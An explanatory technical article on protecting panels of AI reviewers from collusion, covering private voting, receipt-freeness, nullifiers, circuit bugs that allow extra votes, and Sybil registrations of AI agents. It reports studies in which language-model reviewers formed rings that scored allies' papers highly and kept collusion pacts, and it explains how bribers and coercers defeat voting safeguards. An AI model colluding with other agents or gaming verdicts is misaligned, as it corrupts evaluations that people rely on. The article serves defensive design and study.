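# Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure for AI agents: private voting, nullifiers and debate

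## Why judges collude and what a protocol can do about it

Anti-collusion infrastructure is a set of voting rules and cryptographic tools meant to stop judges from profiting by agreeing on a false verdict. The name comes from Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), a voting protocol that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described in a forum post, *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*. The same tools apply to judgement tasks, in which several agents report a verdict on a question and someone combines the reports because nobody can easily check the truth. Language models now do much of this work, and are standard judges in AI evaluation according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of errors in papers that AI research agents write.

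Suppose a panel of five AI reviewers, A to E, votes on whether a submitted result is correct, and three votes are enough to accept it. The submitter gains 1,000 units if the panel accepts, whether or not the result is right. Suppose the result is wrong and each reviewer's operator loses 10 units if it is accepted, because the operators later build on accepted results. Reviewers who spot the error and have no other stake will vote to reject.

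Human reviewers at AI conferences are in a similar position, and some have other stakes. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from the review cycle of AAAI-27, a large AI conference, about the risk that reviewers coordinate which papers they request so they can review one another's work, which requires no outside briber. According to *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the conference ICLR 2027 counts only authors with accepted papers at major venues as qualified reviewers. Under such a rule, a high score helps an ally both get a paper accepted and qualify as a reviewer, while a low score can push a rival out of the reviewer pool.

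### Three ways to the same false verdict

Suppose the panel votes 5–0 to accept the wrong result. The tally alone cannot tell an observer which of three quite different things happened.

A, B and C may have reported a verdict they did not believe because the submitter offered them money, or because the three agreed to pass one another's submissions in turn. Such a deal is vulnerable because each party depends on the others to keep their word.

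The submitter may instead own B, C and D, having registered them under three names. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The submitter doesn't need anyone's promise because it casts all three votes itself. In the discussion under his MACI proposal, Buterin conceded that any such scheme also needs a check on unique identity, since otherwise someone can gather many identities and collude with themselves. MACI's documentation likewise assumes an identity system in which each legitimate member controls one key.

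Five reviewers that run on the same underlying model can all overlook the same flaw without having agreed to anything, and perhaps without any of them gaining from it. *Beyond fabrication* cites earlier work in which a reviewer built on a different model caught errors that a same-model reviewer missed, though the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence. The study also cites evidence that models can recognise and prefer their own output, so five copies of one model may favour a submission that the model wrote.

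A secret ballot helps only against the deal, not the other problems on this list. The owner of B, C and D knows how they voted even when the ballot is secret, and five copies of a model make the same mistake whether or not their votes are secret. Secrecy may even do some harm in these cases, since an auditor without voting records can't notice that B, C and D always vote together.

### A deal needs evidence

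Markets for votes usually work badly in ordinary elections. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) gives three reasons: vote buying is mostly a crime, the seller has no guarantee that the buyer will pay, and a voter with a secret ballot can take the bribe and still vote as she likes. The economist Jac Heckelman credits the secret ballot with ending direct vote buying by political parties, but also with giving incumbents an electoral advantage.

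Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues argue in *B-Privacy* that a bribe works when the briber can make payment depend on the vote, which requires deducing, or at least estimating, how each voter voted. Their evidence comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that govern shared funds by votes on a blockchain. DAO ballots become public by the time voting closes, if not before, and buying votes there has become a business. They put the vote-buying market around one protocol, Curve, at more than $250 million. This shows that buyers operate where votes are easy to check, though it does not prove that openness caused the bribery.

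How much would the submitter have to spend on the five reviewers? Intuition suggests that a panel costs more to corrupt than a single judge. Dal Bó (2000), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that the price can be zero. Carried over to the panel, his scheme runs as follows. The submitter promises each reviewer slightly more than 10 units if it votes to accept together with exactly two others, and nothing in any other case. Now consider the choice from A's side:

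- If fewer than two of the others accept, the result fails whatever A does.
- If three or four of the others accept, the result passes whatever A does, and A's operator loses 10 either way.
- If exactly two of the others accept, A's vote decides. Accepting costs 10 and earns slightly more than 10.

Accepting is never worse for A than refusing, and in one case it is better. The same holds for B, C, D and E, so all five accept. No single vote is then decisive, so the submitter keeps its promise without paying anyone. Dal Bó shows that this holds for committees of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity, so adding reviewers does not by itself protect against it.

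The argument assumes that reviewers believe the promise and care only about the panel's decision. A reviewer that minds voting falsely, or fears an audit of its vote, has something to lose by accepting even when its vote changes nothing, so the free bribe stops working. Still, real cases suggest that bribes for members of a group can be surprisingly small. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* recounts the trial of the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who had at least several million dollars at stake. One juror considered Hoffa's support for a promotion a sufficient bribe, and Hoffa kept making offers after another attempt had come to light. The more votes a briber already seems to have, the less any one juror's vote appears to matter, and the less the juror will ask for it.

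Dal Bó's contract works only if the submitter can see how each reviewer voted. If the votes are hidden, the submitter can still pay based on the outcome, for instance by offering A, B and C a little over 10 units each if the panel accepts. All three then want acceptance. The submitter now pays a little over 30 units in total, whereas under Dal Bó's contract it paid none. That is still worthwhile with 1,000 units at stake, so secrecy alone protects a panel poorly when the submitter has far more to win than the reviewers have to lose. Breckenridge and colleagues accept that no system can eliminate bribery and instead measure the least a briber must spend to succeed. Secrecy can also fail on a small panel because a published tally of 5–0 reveals every vote, even if the ballots themselves stay secret.

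All of this concerns colluders who distrust one another. Colluders who trust one another need no evidence of how each voted, so a secret ballot would do little to stop them. There is some evidence that language-model agents may trust one another in this way. Li and colleagues ran simulated conferences in which reviewers built on DeepSeek or Qwen models belonged to rings of five. When ring members had the chance to give an ally's paper the top score, they did so 88–100% of the time for DeepSeek and 83–100% for Qwen. The experimenters built in some of this loyalty, since where reviewers could both collude and mark down outsiders, ring members' default goal was the ring's joint acceptances. When DeepSeek agents chose their own allies, they honoured 69–93% of their pacts.

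### Where the ideas come from

The oldest source is election cryptography. Early electronic voting schemes let voters check that their vote counted, but this also gave them proof of how they had voted. In *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994) pointed out that such a receipt makes vote buying and coercion practical again. They asked for receipt-freeness, which means that voters cannot produce convincing evidence of their vote even if they want to.

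Buterin (2019) brought the problem to blockchains in *On Collusion*, which starts from Bihu, a Chinese writing platform where users staked tokens on articles, which earned tokens for the writers. A user with *n* tokens and *k* upvotes per day, each worth *q* per token held, could upvote their own dummy accounts and collect *n* × *k* × *q* a day. If everyone does this, the platform merely pays interest on token holdings. Bihu favoured articles with a lot of support when it gave out rewards, which in Buterin's view created two new weaknesses: very rich users can still upvote themselves, and anyone can pay others for upvotes.

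His general argument covers any scheme that rewards work of small value to many people. A writer might have ten thousand readers, each of whom can release one dollar to the writer from a common fund. Doing so must cost a reader far less than a dollar, or hardly anyone will bother. But then an attacker with ten thousand fake accounts can release ten thousand dollars to itself at the same low cost per account. An attacker with a single account can pay ten thousand real users a cent each, a hundred dollars in all, to release their dollars to the attacker.

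Buterin traces this to a result from cooperative game theory, which studies games where players can act in groups. If any majority can seize a fixed pot and divide it, no division is stable, because some majority can always gain by changing it. Suppose three players begin with a third each. Two of them cut out the other and take half each. The excluded player then offers one of the pair two thirds to switch sides, and whoever is left with nothing can make the same kind of offer. A panel of three reviewers who jointly control a reward is in the same position, so no way of sharing it will be stable.

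Buterin considers two responses to collusion. The first is to look for mechanisms in which extra accounts and side deals give no advantage. In his example, a trusted moderation panel rules on a small random share of posts, and people who voted on those posts win or lose money depending on whether they agreed with the panel. He admits that this only extends the judgement of a panel people already trust to more posts. To use this approach with the five reviewers, somebody would have to be able to check at least a sample of the results.

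The other way is to give each participant one identity that they cannot credibly sell. A protocol can't stop voters from selling their keys, but it can let them replace those keys secretly, with no way to prove whether they did, so a buyer can't tell whether a key still works. MACI grew out of this idea. Buterin acknowledged that it doesn't stop a group of friends from sitting together and voting together. Nor does it stop a company that creates and stores a user's key from voting with it unnoticed, because a ballot that hides votes from bribers hides this too. He does not discuss voters who make the same mistake without colluding.

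The subject also draws on mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. Examples include Dal Bó's bribery model and peer prediction, a family of payment rules that score a report against other reports when no answer key exists. AI safety research contributed debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge and each has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

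### The cryptographic tools

A *hash* is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find another file with the same hash or recover the file from its hash. The submitter can publish the hash of its result before the review, so that reviewer C can confirm that it received that file.

A *commitment* fixes a hidden message so that its author can reveal it later but cannot change it. Reviewer A can commit by publishing the hash of "reject" joined to a long random string, and reveal the vote and the string after the others have voted. Without the random string, anyone could hash "accept" and "reject", the only two possible votes, and see which one matches.

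With *public-key encryption*, anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can open it. Reviewer B can therefore post its vote in public, encrypted with the vote counter's public key, and only the counter can read it. A *digital signature* is made with the private key and checked with the public key. If B signs its ballot, the counter knows that it came from someone who holds B's private key. Anyone who has that key can act as B, which is why *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls signing authority on a blockchain a bearer asset, like cash.

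A *Merkle tree* condenses a long list into a single hash. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. In a registry of 1,024 reviewers, D can prove that its key is on the list by showing ten hashes along the path to the root, and the checker doesn't need the other 1,023 keys.

A *zero-knowledge proof* proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. For example, the counter can prove that the encrypted ballots add up to 3–2 without showing who voted which way. MACI uses a compact variety called a zk-SNARK.

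An *append-only public ledger* is a record that anyone can read and add to but nobody can delete from. Blockchains are the usual example. If E posts its encrypted ballot there, the counter cannot lose it without anyone being able to notice. Many blockchains also run smart contracts, programs that hold and pay out money by fixed rules.

A briber can use several of these tools just as well. A can prove how it voted by showing someone the random string that opens its commitment. B can give a zero-knowledge proof that its encrypted ballot contains "accept". A smart contract can hold the bribe and release it when it receives such a proof, so, as Hacking Distributed observed, the vote seller no longer has to worry that the buyer will not pay.

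## Votes that cannot be proved to anyone else

Encryption hides a vote from people the voter doesn't want to tell, but a voter who takes a bribe wants the briber to know how they voted. Election cryptographers therefore use several definitions of privacy, each of which assumes a more powerful attacker than the last.

*Ballot secrecy* means that the voting process reveals nothing about anyone's vote beyond what follows from the result. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2002) makes this precise by requiring that someone who reads the whole public record, but has no contact with the voters, be no better at guessing a vote than someone who sees only the tally. A 5–0 tally reveals how all five voters voted, but it doesn't violate ballot secrecy under this definition.

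A voting system is *receipt-free* if voters can't prove how they voted, even when they cooperate with a briber. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), an overview of election security, requires this to hold even if a voter breaks the protocol to try to get proof. A receipt here means evidence of how someone voted. In *Three Voting Protocols*, Rivest and Smith give voters a slip to take home so they can check that their ballot is on the public record. This is harmless because the slip doesn't show how they voted.

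*Coercion resistance* means that a voter can cast the vote she wants without the coercer being able to tell whether she followed orders. The orders may include abstaining or handing over her keys. Authors distinguish receipt-freeness from coercion resistance in slightly different ways. For instance, *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) describes receipt-freeness as a defence against only passive attacks.

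### Encryption leaves a receipt

Ordinary encrypted voting gives ballot secrecy without receipt-freeness. ElGamal, an encryption method common in voting systems, shows why, even with numbers small enough to check by hand. Do all multiplication modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The public base is *g* = 2. The vote counter's private key is 5, so its public key is *h* = 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. Code "accept" as 2 and "reject" as 3. To encrypt a vote *m*, a reviewer picks a random number *r* and posts the pair

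(*g*^*r*, *m* × *h*^*r*).

Reviewer A votes to accept and picks *r* = 3. The first number is 2³ = 8. For the second, 9³ leaves a remainder of 16, and 2 × 16 = 32 leaves a remainder of 9. A posts (8, 9). The counter raises 8 to its private key, gets 16, divides it out of 9 and recovers 2, "accept". With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody else could do this.

But A can tell the submitter that *r* was 3. The submitter encrypts "accept" with *r* = 3, gets (8, 9) and finds that pair on the public record. A can't lie about the vote, because "reject" with *r* = 3 gives (8, 2), and no other *r* from 0 to 10 makes the first number 8.

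*BeleniosRF* (Chaidos, Cortier and colleagues, 2016) points out this receipt in Helios, a voting system that UCLouvain in Belgium has used to elect its president. Helios keeps votes private and lets anyone check the count, but its designers recommend it only where coercion is unlikely.

Deniable encryption, which lets a sender claim later that a message said something else, does not stop voters from proving how they voted. Hirt and Sako (2000) explain in *Efficient Receipt-Free Voting Based on Homomorphic Encryption* that it helps a voter who wants to lie to a coercer, but a voter who wants the bribe can choose to make her encryption undeniable.

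Hirt and Sako also found a receipt in one of the two protocols with which Tuinstra and Benaloh introduced the idea of receipt-freeness. Both protocols relied on a physical voting booth. In one, a single authority counts the votes and learns how everyone voted. The receipt is in the other, which splits each vote among several authorities so that none of them learns it.

The weakness is in the step where a voter proves that her hidden vote is valid, meaning either 0 or 1. She submits her vote as part of a pair that contains a 0 and a 1 in random order, along with *n* more such pairs. For each extra pair, she must either open it or show whether its order matches that of the first pair, depending on a coin toss. A voter who wants to prove her vote to a briber can take the orders from the hash of some string instead of choosing them at random, while otherwise following the protocol. She later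 gives the briber the string, and he checks that everything she revealed agrees with the hash. If it does, the chance that she misreported her vote is at most 2^−*n*.

### Commit and reveal

A simpler way to hide votes temporarily is to have everyone commit first. Suppose the five reviewers must vote by noon. Before noon, each publishes a hash commitment made from its name, its vote and a random string, and it opens the commitment after noon.

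If votes appeared as they came in, E could skip the review and copy A's vote. Commitments prevent this by showing E only A's hash. The hash must also include the voter's name, or E could post A's hash as its own, wait for A to open it and then repeat the opening. Chaidos and colleagues found a copying attack on an earlier encrypted voting scheme and blocked it by tying each ballot to its voter.

The last reviewer to reveal can also change the outcome by withholding a vote. Suppose A and B have revealed "accept", C and D have revealed "reject", and E committed to "accept" but now prefers the result to fail. If E stays silent, only two acceptances count. The panel needs a rule for missing votes, such as a deposit that a silent reviewer loses.

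Commit-and-reveal doesn't stop a briber who is willing to wait. After noon every vote is public with a name attached, so the submitter only has to promise to pay later. Dal Bó's contract then works fully, and a smart contract can pay out on the revealed votes. A submitter who doesn't want to wait can do even better by computing a hash of "accept" itself and giving it to A to post, because A can then open that commitment only as "accept". Commit-and-reveal makes sense where the worry is lazy copying and nobody has a reason to buy votes.

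### Taking the random number away from the voter

If knowing *r* gives a voter a receipt, someone else has to contribute to the randomness. In BeleniosRF, proposed by Chaidos and colleagues, the voting server re-randomises every ballot before publishing it. In a simplified version with the toy numbers, A sends (8, 9). The server secretly picks 4 and multiplies the two numbers by 2⁴ and 9⁴, which gives (13, 8). The ballot still decrypts to "accept", but its random number is now 7, and A knows only its own 3. A can check that its vote wasn't changed because the ballot carries a signature that the server can adapt to the new ballot but can't transfer to a different vote.

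The system now relies on the server not to leak its random number to the submitter. Chaidos and colleagues also admit that the server and the registrar that issued the voters' signing keys could together change votes unnoticed. Letting voters create their own signing keys removes that danger but makes the system less convenient.

Hirt and Sako instead have the authorities prepare the encrypted votes. They start with a public list containing one encryption of "accept" and one of "reject". Each authority in turn re-encrypts the entries, shuffles them and publicly proves that it did so honestly, but reveals the new order only to A. A follows the shuffles and votes by announcing the position of its choice, such as "the second entry". Each authority also gives A a proof of the order that A could have forged with A's own key. A can trust the proof because A knows it didn't forge it, but the submitter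 can't tell whether A did.

The private messages must travel over an *untappable channel*, where even the recipient can't prove what arrived. Encryption isn't enough, because if the submitter can record the encrypted messages, A can hand over the decryption key. Hirt and Sako think some physical assumption of this kind is probably unavoidable.

### Orders that need no receipt

A voter who can't prove how she voted can still obey orders that the coercer can check. Juels and colleagues list three attacks on receipt-free systems.

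The coercer can make a vote random. In Hirt and Sako's system, the submitter can order a reviewer to announce the first entry on its list, even if neither of them knows which vote it contains. If all five reviewers would have rejected the result and the submitter gives this order to three of them, all three votes are "accept" one time in eight. With 1,000 units at stake, that chance is worth 125 units to the submitter. If it gives the order to all five, the panel accepts the result half the time.

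A submitter can also forbid a reviewer to vote. Suppose A and B want to accept, C, D and E want to reject, and a majority of votes cast decides. If the public record shows who has voted, the submitter can threaten C and D into not voting and win 2–1. This is why Juels and colleagues say that any coercion-resistant system needs an anonymous channel for casting ballots that hides even whether someone voted.

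Finally, the submitter can demand the reviewer's private key, check it against the public key and vote in the reviewer's place.

Their definition of coercion resistance covers all of these with a game. A coin toss decides whether the targeted voter submits or resists. If she submits, she gives the attacker her real key and does not vote. If she resists, she gives him a fake key and votes as she likes. The attacker can cast ballots with whatever key he received, sees the public record and the tally, and guesses which way the coin fell. Juels and colleagues compare his success with that of an attacker in an ideal election, who learns only the tally and can't use keys to find out anything else. The system is coercion-resistant if

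|Succ(real) − Succ(ideal)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*k* as the key length *k* grows.

The ideal attacker can learn a lot from the tally of a small panel. Suppose the submitter orders A to accept and thinks each of the other four reviewers is equally likely to vote either way. It guesses that A obeyed if at least three votes are "accept", and disobeyed otherwise. This guess is right 11 times out of 16, or 69% of the time, against 50% for a blind guess. With a hundred other voters instead of four, the same method is right only 54% of the time. If the submitter knows that the other four will reject, it can work out A's vote from the tally. Juels and colleagues note that this last problem affects every election system, since protection depends on the attacker's uncertainty about the other votes. That uncertainty is very small in a panel of five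 reviewers who usually agree.

### Fake credentials and revoting

The scheme by Juels and colleagues lets a voter deceive the coercer with a fake credential. At registration, A receives a secret random number as its credential, and the registrar publishes an encrypted copy on the voter roll. A's ballot contains its encrypted vote and its encrypted credential. After voting ends, the talliers remove duplicates and shuffle both the ballots and the roll. They then compare the credentials without decrypting them, discard every ballot whose credential has no match on the roll, and decrypt the remaining votes.

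When the submitter demands A's credential, A hands over a made-up random number instead. The submitter can vote with it and see the ballot on the record, but the talliers will later discard that ballot. A casts its real vote when unobserved.

The talliers reveal how many ballots they dropped. If the submitter's ballot is the only fake on a panel of five, a count of one exposes A, so the authorities or other participants must add invalid ballots of their own. The method is also slow, because the work grows with the square of the number of voters, though that would hardly matter for five reviewers.

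Registration is the larger difficulty, because A must receive the credential over an untappable channel. Juels and colleagues suggest postal mail or a visit in person. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) identifies a further gap in Civitas, a voting system based on their design. Dishonest registration officials can tell the coercer who has registered, so he can order a voter not to register.

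In *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2022), voters register in a supervised booth where devices are not allowed. A kiosk prints real and fake credentials, each with what looks like a proof that it is real. For a real credential, the kiosk prints its commitment, the voter picks an envelope with a random code on it, and the kiosk prints its answer to that code. For a fake one, the voter picks the envelope before the kiosk prints anything, so the kiosk has the code in advance and can forge the proof. The finished papers look the same, and only the voter knows the order of the steps. In a trial with 41 doctoral students, an unusually educated group, only 42.5% gave the system's usability a grade of B or higher.

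Revoting requires less of the voter. She does whatever the coercer demands, then votes again later, and only her last ballot counts. Estonia has used this for years, though according to *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) its system doesn't let everyone verify the count. MACI similarly lets a voter undo what she did for a briber, by changing her key in secret.

The coercer must not be able to tell that a later ballot replaced the one he ordered. Even without voters' names, he can order a voter to cast exactly 1,009 ballots and then check for a group of that size when the talliers sort ballots by voter. *VoteAgain* (Lueks, Querejeta-Azurmendi and Troncoso, 2020) prevents this with dummy ballots. Suppose two voters cast four ballots in total, and the coercer ordered one of them to cast two. If she obeyed, the groups are 2 and 2, and if she voted again, they are 3 and 1. The server adds dummy voters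 with 1 and 3 ballots in the first case and 2 and 2 in the second, so the coercer sees groups of 1, 2, 2 and 3 either way.

This makes revoting fast. For an election with 176,574 voters, Lueks and colleagues estimate under 14 minutes of work on one processor core, compared with 1.8 years for an earlier method. But voters must trust both the authority that checks their identity and the server that sorts the ballots not to help the coercer. The earlier method spread that trust over several parties.

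Lueks and colleagues compare what the two approaches require of voters:

| Requirement | Fake credentials | Revoting |
|---|---|---|
| Registration without coercion | Needed | Not needed |
| Lying convincingly to the coercer | Needed | Not needed |
| Keeping a secret, on a device or in memory | Needed | Not needed |
| Time away from the coercer | At registration and at some point during voting | After the coercion, before voting closes |
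| Proof of identity that a coercer can't take or copy | At registration | During voting |

They argue that revoting is harder to attack on a large scale, because a coercer must watch every victim until the vote closes. With fake credentials, he can work through his victims over the whole registration period. Merino and colleagues see an advantage in fake credentials, because a coercer who believes he already holds the real credential has less reason to come back at the next election. That advantage disappears for a panel that votes once, with a short deadline, but the submitter also has only five reviewers to watch. It could give its orders a minute before the deadline, leaving no time for another vote.

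Neither approach works against a coercer who watches the voter throughout, as *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* acknowledges. This limitation is more serious for software than for people, who can usually find some time alone. Whoever controls the machine that runs reviewer A can read A's memory, copy its credential and see every ballot it sends. A could use a fake credential or a later vote to deceive an outside submitter, but not its own operator, who can watch it at every moment.

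## Nullifiers: one anonymous vote per registered identity

If ballots carry no names, the system needs another way to stop reviewer A from voting twice. In the scheme by Juels and colleagues, the talliers find duplicates by comparing encrypted credentials after voting closes. A *nullifier* lets anyone spot duplicates without the talliers. It is a value that a voter computes from a secret and publishes next to the vote. A second vote in the same poll produces the same value, but the value doesn't identify the voter.

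### An anonymous vote with Semaphore

Semaphore is a protocol for sending anonymous messages as a member of a group. It runs on Ethereum, and its documentation comes from Privacy & Scaling Explorations (PSE), a team that builds cryptographic tools. Going by PSE's *Circuits* and PSE's *Semaphore V4 has been released*, the panel of five could use it like this:

1. A creates a private and a public key and hashes the public key. The hash is A's identity commitment. Whoever runs the panel puts it in a public Merkle tree with the other four.
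2. To vote, A makes a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the secret behind one of the commitments in the tree. The proof shows the root of the tree but not A's path to it, so nobody learns which commitment is A's.
3. A publishes nullifier = H(secret, poll id), where H is a hash function. The same proof shows that this secret is the one behind the commitment, so A can't make up a nullifier.
4. A attaches its vote as a public message. The proof covers the message too, so nobody can copy the proof and change "accept" to "reject".
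5. A smart contract checks the proof and looks for the nullifier in its list of used ones. If the nullifier is there, the contract rejects the vote. Otherwise it counts the vote and stores the nullifier.

If A tries again with "reject", it gets a new proof but the same nullifier, so the contract refuses the second vote. The nullifier must come from the secret, not the public commitment. Otherwise the submitter could hash all five commitments with the poll id and see who cast each vote.

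The hash also needs the poll id. If the nullifier were only H(secret), the contract would have to either block A from every poll after its first or accept the same value once per poll. In the second case, the ledger would hold A's whole voting history under one pseudonym, and a single clue could expose all of it. For example, if everyone knew that A was offline during one poll, the only pseudonym missing from that poll would be A's. With the poll id in the hash, A's nullifiers from poll 12 and poll 13 look like unrelated random strings.

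Semaphore calls the poll id the *scope*. PSE suggests using the group's id if each member should vote only once, but a standing panel that judges many results needs a new id for each result. The contract also has to check that a vote carries the right id, because otherwise a voter could vote once under "poll 12" and again under "poll 12b".

This anonymity lasts only while A's key stays secret. Someone who obtains the key next year can compute A's nullifier for every past poll and look up the votes. PSE's *Semaphore V4* also warns that using one identity in several groups puts all those groups at risk. By default, the contract accepts proofs against an old Merkle root for an hour, so a reviewer expelled for taking bribes could still vote in a poll that closes within that hour.

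### Bugs that allow a second vote

All this depends on the *circuit*, the set of equations that a zero-knowledge proof must satisfy. If one equation is missing, people can prove false statements, and auditors have found several such gaps.

PSE's *Semaphore 4.0.0 Audit* lists two critical issues. The first was that the contract didn't check who was adding members to a group, so anyone could add them. The second was that the circuit didn't limit the size of the secret, which could let someone vote twice, as the toy numbers from the ElGamal example show. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so 2⁷ and 2¹⁸ both leave a remainder of 13. A voter with the public key 13 could use 7 as the secret for one vote and 18 for the next, because both secrets match the same commitment but give different nullifiers.

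Another gap let outsiders vote, as PSE's *Under-Constrained Bug in BinaryMerkleRoot Circuit (Fixed in v2.0.0)* (2025) explains. At each level of the Merkle tree, a selector tells the circuit whether the prover's node is on the left or the right of its pair. Selector 0 keeps the two numbers in order and selector 1 swaps them. For a node *u*, its neighbour *v* and a selector *s*, a circuit of this kind computes the pair

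(*u* + *s* × (*v* − *u*), *v* + *s* × (*u* − *v*)).

The circuit never checked that *s* was 0 or 1. Suppose the real tree contains the pair (4, 10). An outsider enters *u* = 8, *v* = 6 and *s* = 2 and gets (4, 10), so the rest of the proof passes even though 8 is not in the tree. The security firm OtterSec reported the bug, and PSE fixed it by forcing the selectors to be 0 or 1.

MACI can use Semaphore to decide who may register, and it has its own nullifier for joining polls. Liao and Kumar (2026) audited MACI for the security firm HashCloak, and their first finding was that a user could register and vote several times with one Semaphore identity. Nullifiers are sound in principle, but a small programming error can let someone cast extra votes without being identified.

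### When the second message reveals the secret

Semaphore's contract can reject a second vote because every vote passes through it. A peer-to-peer chat has no single point that sees every message, so a spammer can send different messages to different parts of the network. A *rate-limiting nullifier* (RLN) deals with this by making the second message expose the sender's secret.

Members pay a deposit when they register. A member's secret and the current time period together fix a straight line, and each message reveals one point on it. In the notation of Vac's *RLN v1*, a specification of the protocol, the line is

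*y* = *a*₀ + *x* × *a*₁, with *a*₁ = H(*a*₀, period id).

Here *a*₀ is the secret and *x* is a hash of the message. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the point lies on the sender's line.

Take a sender with secret 7 whose slope in this period is 3, and calculate modulo 11, so *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The first message hashes to 1, and the sender publishes the point (1, 10). This tells others nothing about the secret, because every number from 0 to 10 could be the secret with some slope. For instance, secret 4 with slope 6 also gives (1, 10). The second message hashes to 2. Since 7 + 6 = 13 leaves 2, the sender publishes (2, 2). Now anyone can work out the line:

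- The slope is (2 − 10) / (2 − 1) = −8, which is 3 modulo 11.
- The secret is 10 − 3 × 1 = 7.

In the next period the slope changes, say to 5, and a message that hashes to 2 gives (2, 6). Anyone who combines this with the old point (1, 10) gets a slope of 7 and the wrong secret, 3. So one message per period is safe. The sender also publishes a hash of the slope, so others can tell when two points are on the same line. To allow *m* messages per period, the protocol replaces the line with a curve that takes *m* + 1 points to determine, as an Electisec audit (2023) describes.

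Whoever recovers the secret can take the sender's deposit, according to Rate-Limiting Nullifier's *Technical side of RLN*. Electisec's audit notes that this penalty doesn't grow with the amount of spam, so a sender loses the same deposit for one extra message as for a thousand.

RLN adds little for a panel whose votes all go through one contract, since the contract already rejects a second vote from the same identity. RLN's deposit doesn't make votes more expensive to buy, either. PSE's *Rate-Limiting Nullifier (RLN)* explains that members withdraw their deposit by proving that they know the secret, so a reviewer who sells its secret also lets the buyer withdraw its deposit. If the deposit is 50 units, the submitter can pay 50 units more for the secret, vote with it, and then withdraw the 50. The deposit does make the trade riskier for whoever has to move first.

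### What a nullifier leaves open

Semaphore doesn't stop A from selling its vote. A can sell its secret, like any other voting key, or keep it and prove its vote by telling the submitter its nullifier before voting. Nobody without the secret could know that value in advance, so the submitter can pay A when it appears next to "accept". Because A can prove its vote this way, the ballot isn't receipt-free, even though it is anonymous.

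Designers who want both properties combine Semaphore with other systems. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (Gangemi and Manzano Kharman, 2023) proposes a court in which judges vote through Semaphore and MACI. To keep one person from becoming several judges, the court also relies on Proof of Humanity, a register that adds people after others have vouched for them.

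They need that register because a nullifier only enforces one vote per registration. If the submitter has put three commitments in the tree, it gets three valid nullifiers, and the contract accepts all three votes. The cryptography can't decide who gets into the tree, so someone has to.

There are several ways to decide which humans can register. World ID, which uses Semaphore according to *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024), scans people's irises. BrightID has users vouch for one another. *SmartphoneDemocracy* (Jóźwik and Pouwelse, 2025) uses the European Union's digital identity wallet. A verifier checks the voter's official credential and issues an anonymous one that works once. Jóźwik and Pouwelse admit that everyone has to trust this verifier and call it a temporary compromise.

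### What counts as one agent

None of these methods works for software. They work for people because a person has one pair of eyes and one citizenship, and can't easily make another person. The operator of reviewer B can copy it in seconds, give each copy a fresh key and register them all. Each copy can read a paper and return a verdict, so it isn't a fake in the usual sense.

A registry could instead require each agent to have a human sponsor with a proof of personhood. That would make registrations scarce again, but the registry would be counting sponsors. A company with fifty employees could use them to sponsor fifty agents, and people who don't care about the panel's verdicts might lend their names for a small fee.

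Common definitions of an agent don't settle the matter. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, defines an agent by its identifier, its keys, its declared capabilities, a reference to its model (which may be opaque) and its level of autonomy. This definition doesn't include the owner, and it treats two copies of one program with different keys as two agents. *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* (Gürel, Şen and Yayla, 2026) points out that standard RLN treats one party with one secret key as the unit of identity, authorisation and punishment.

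Suppose the submitter owns B, C and D, while A and E belong to two other companies, and all five run on the same model. The panel then has five keys, three owners and one model. It should count as three independent voters when the threat is a Sybil attack, because the submitter directs B, C and D and sees their votes even when the ballot is secret. If the concern is mistakes made by the shared model, the panel should count as only one voter, however many owners there are.

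A nullifier scheme counts one vote from each of the five keys. Because the nullifiers change from poll to poll, they also hide voting patterns that might reveal that the keys have a common owner.

### Fake reviewers in a registry of AI agents

There is now good data on what happens when registration is almost free. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain and publishing reviews of them, so that an agent can decide whether to deal with a stranger. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base a few days later. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on all three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

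They found 173,473 registered agents, but most are placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total there, and the largest created 182. The number has kept growing, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

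Reviews work much like votes. The registry's only rule against cheating is that an agent's owner and authorised operators can't review it. An owner can get around this by opening a new account, and reviewers don't have to show that they ever used the agent. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

Xiong and colleagues looked for related reviewers by tracing each one back to its first funder, that funder's first funder and so on, and grouping reviewers whose trails led to the same account. They could do this because a new account can't pay transaction fees until somebody sends it funds, and the blockchain records who did so first. They left out funders that were smart contracts, because many unrelated users may receive funds through the same contract.

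| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
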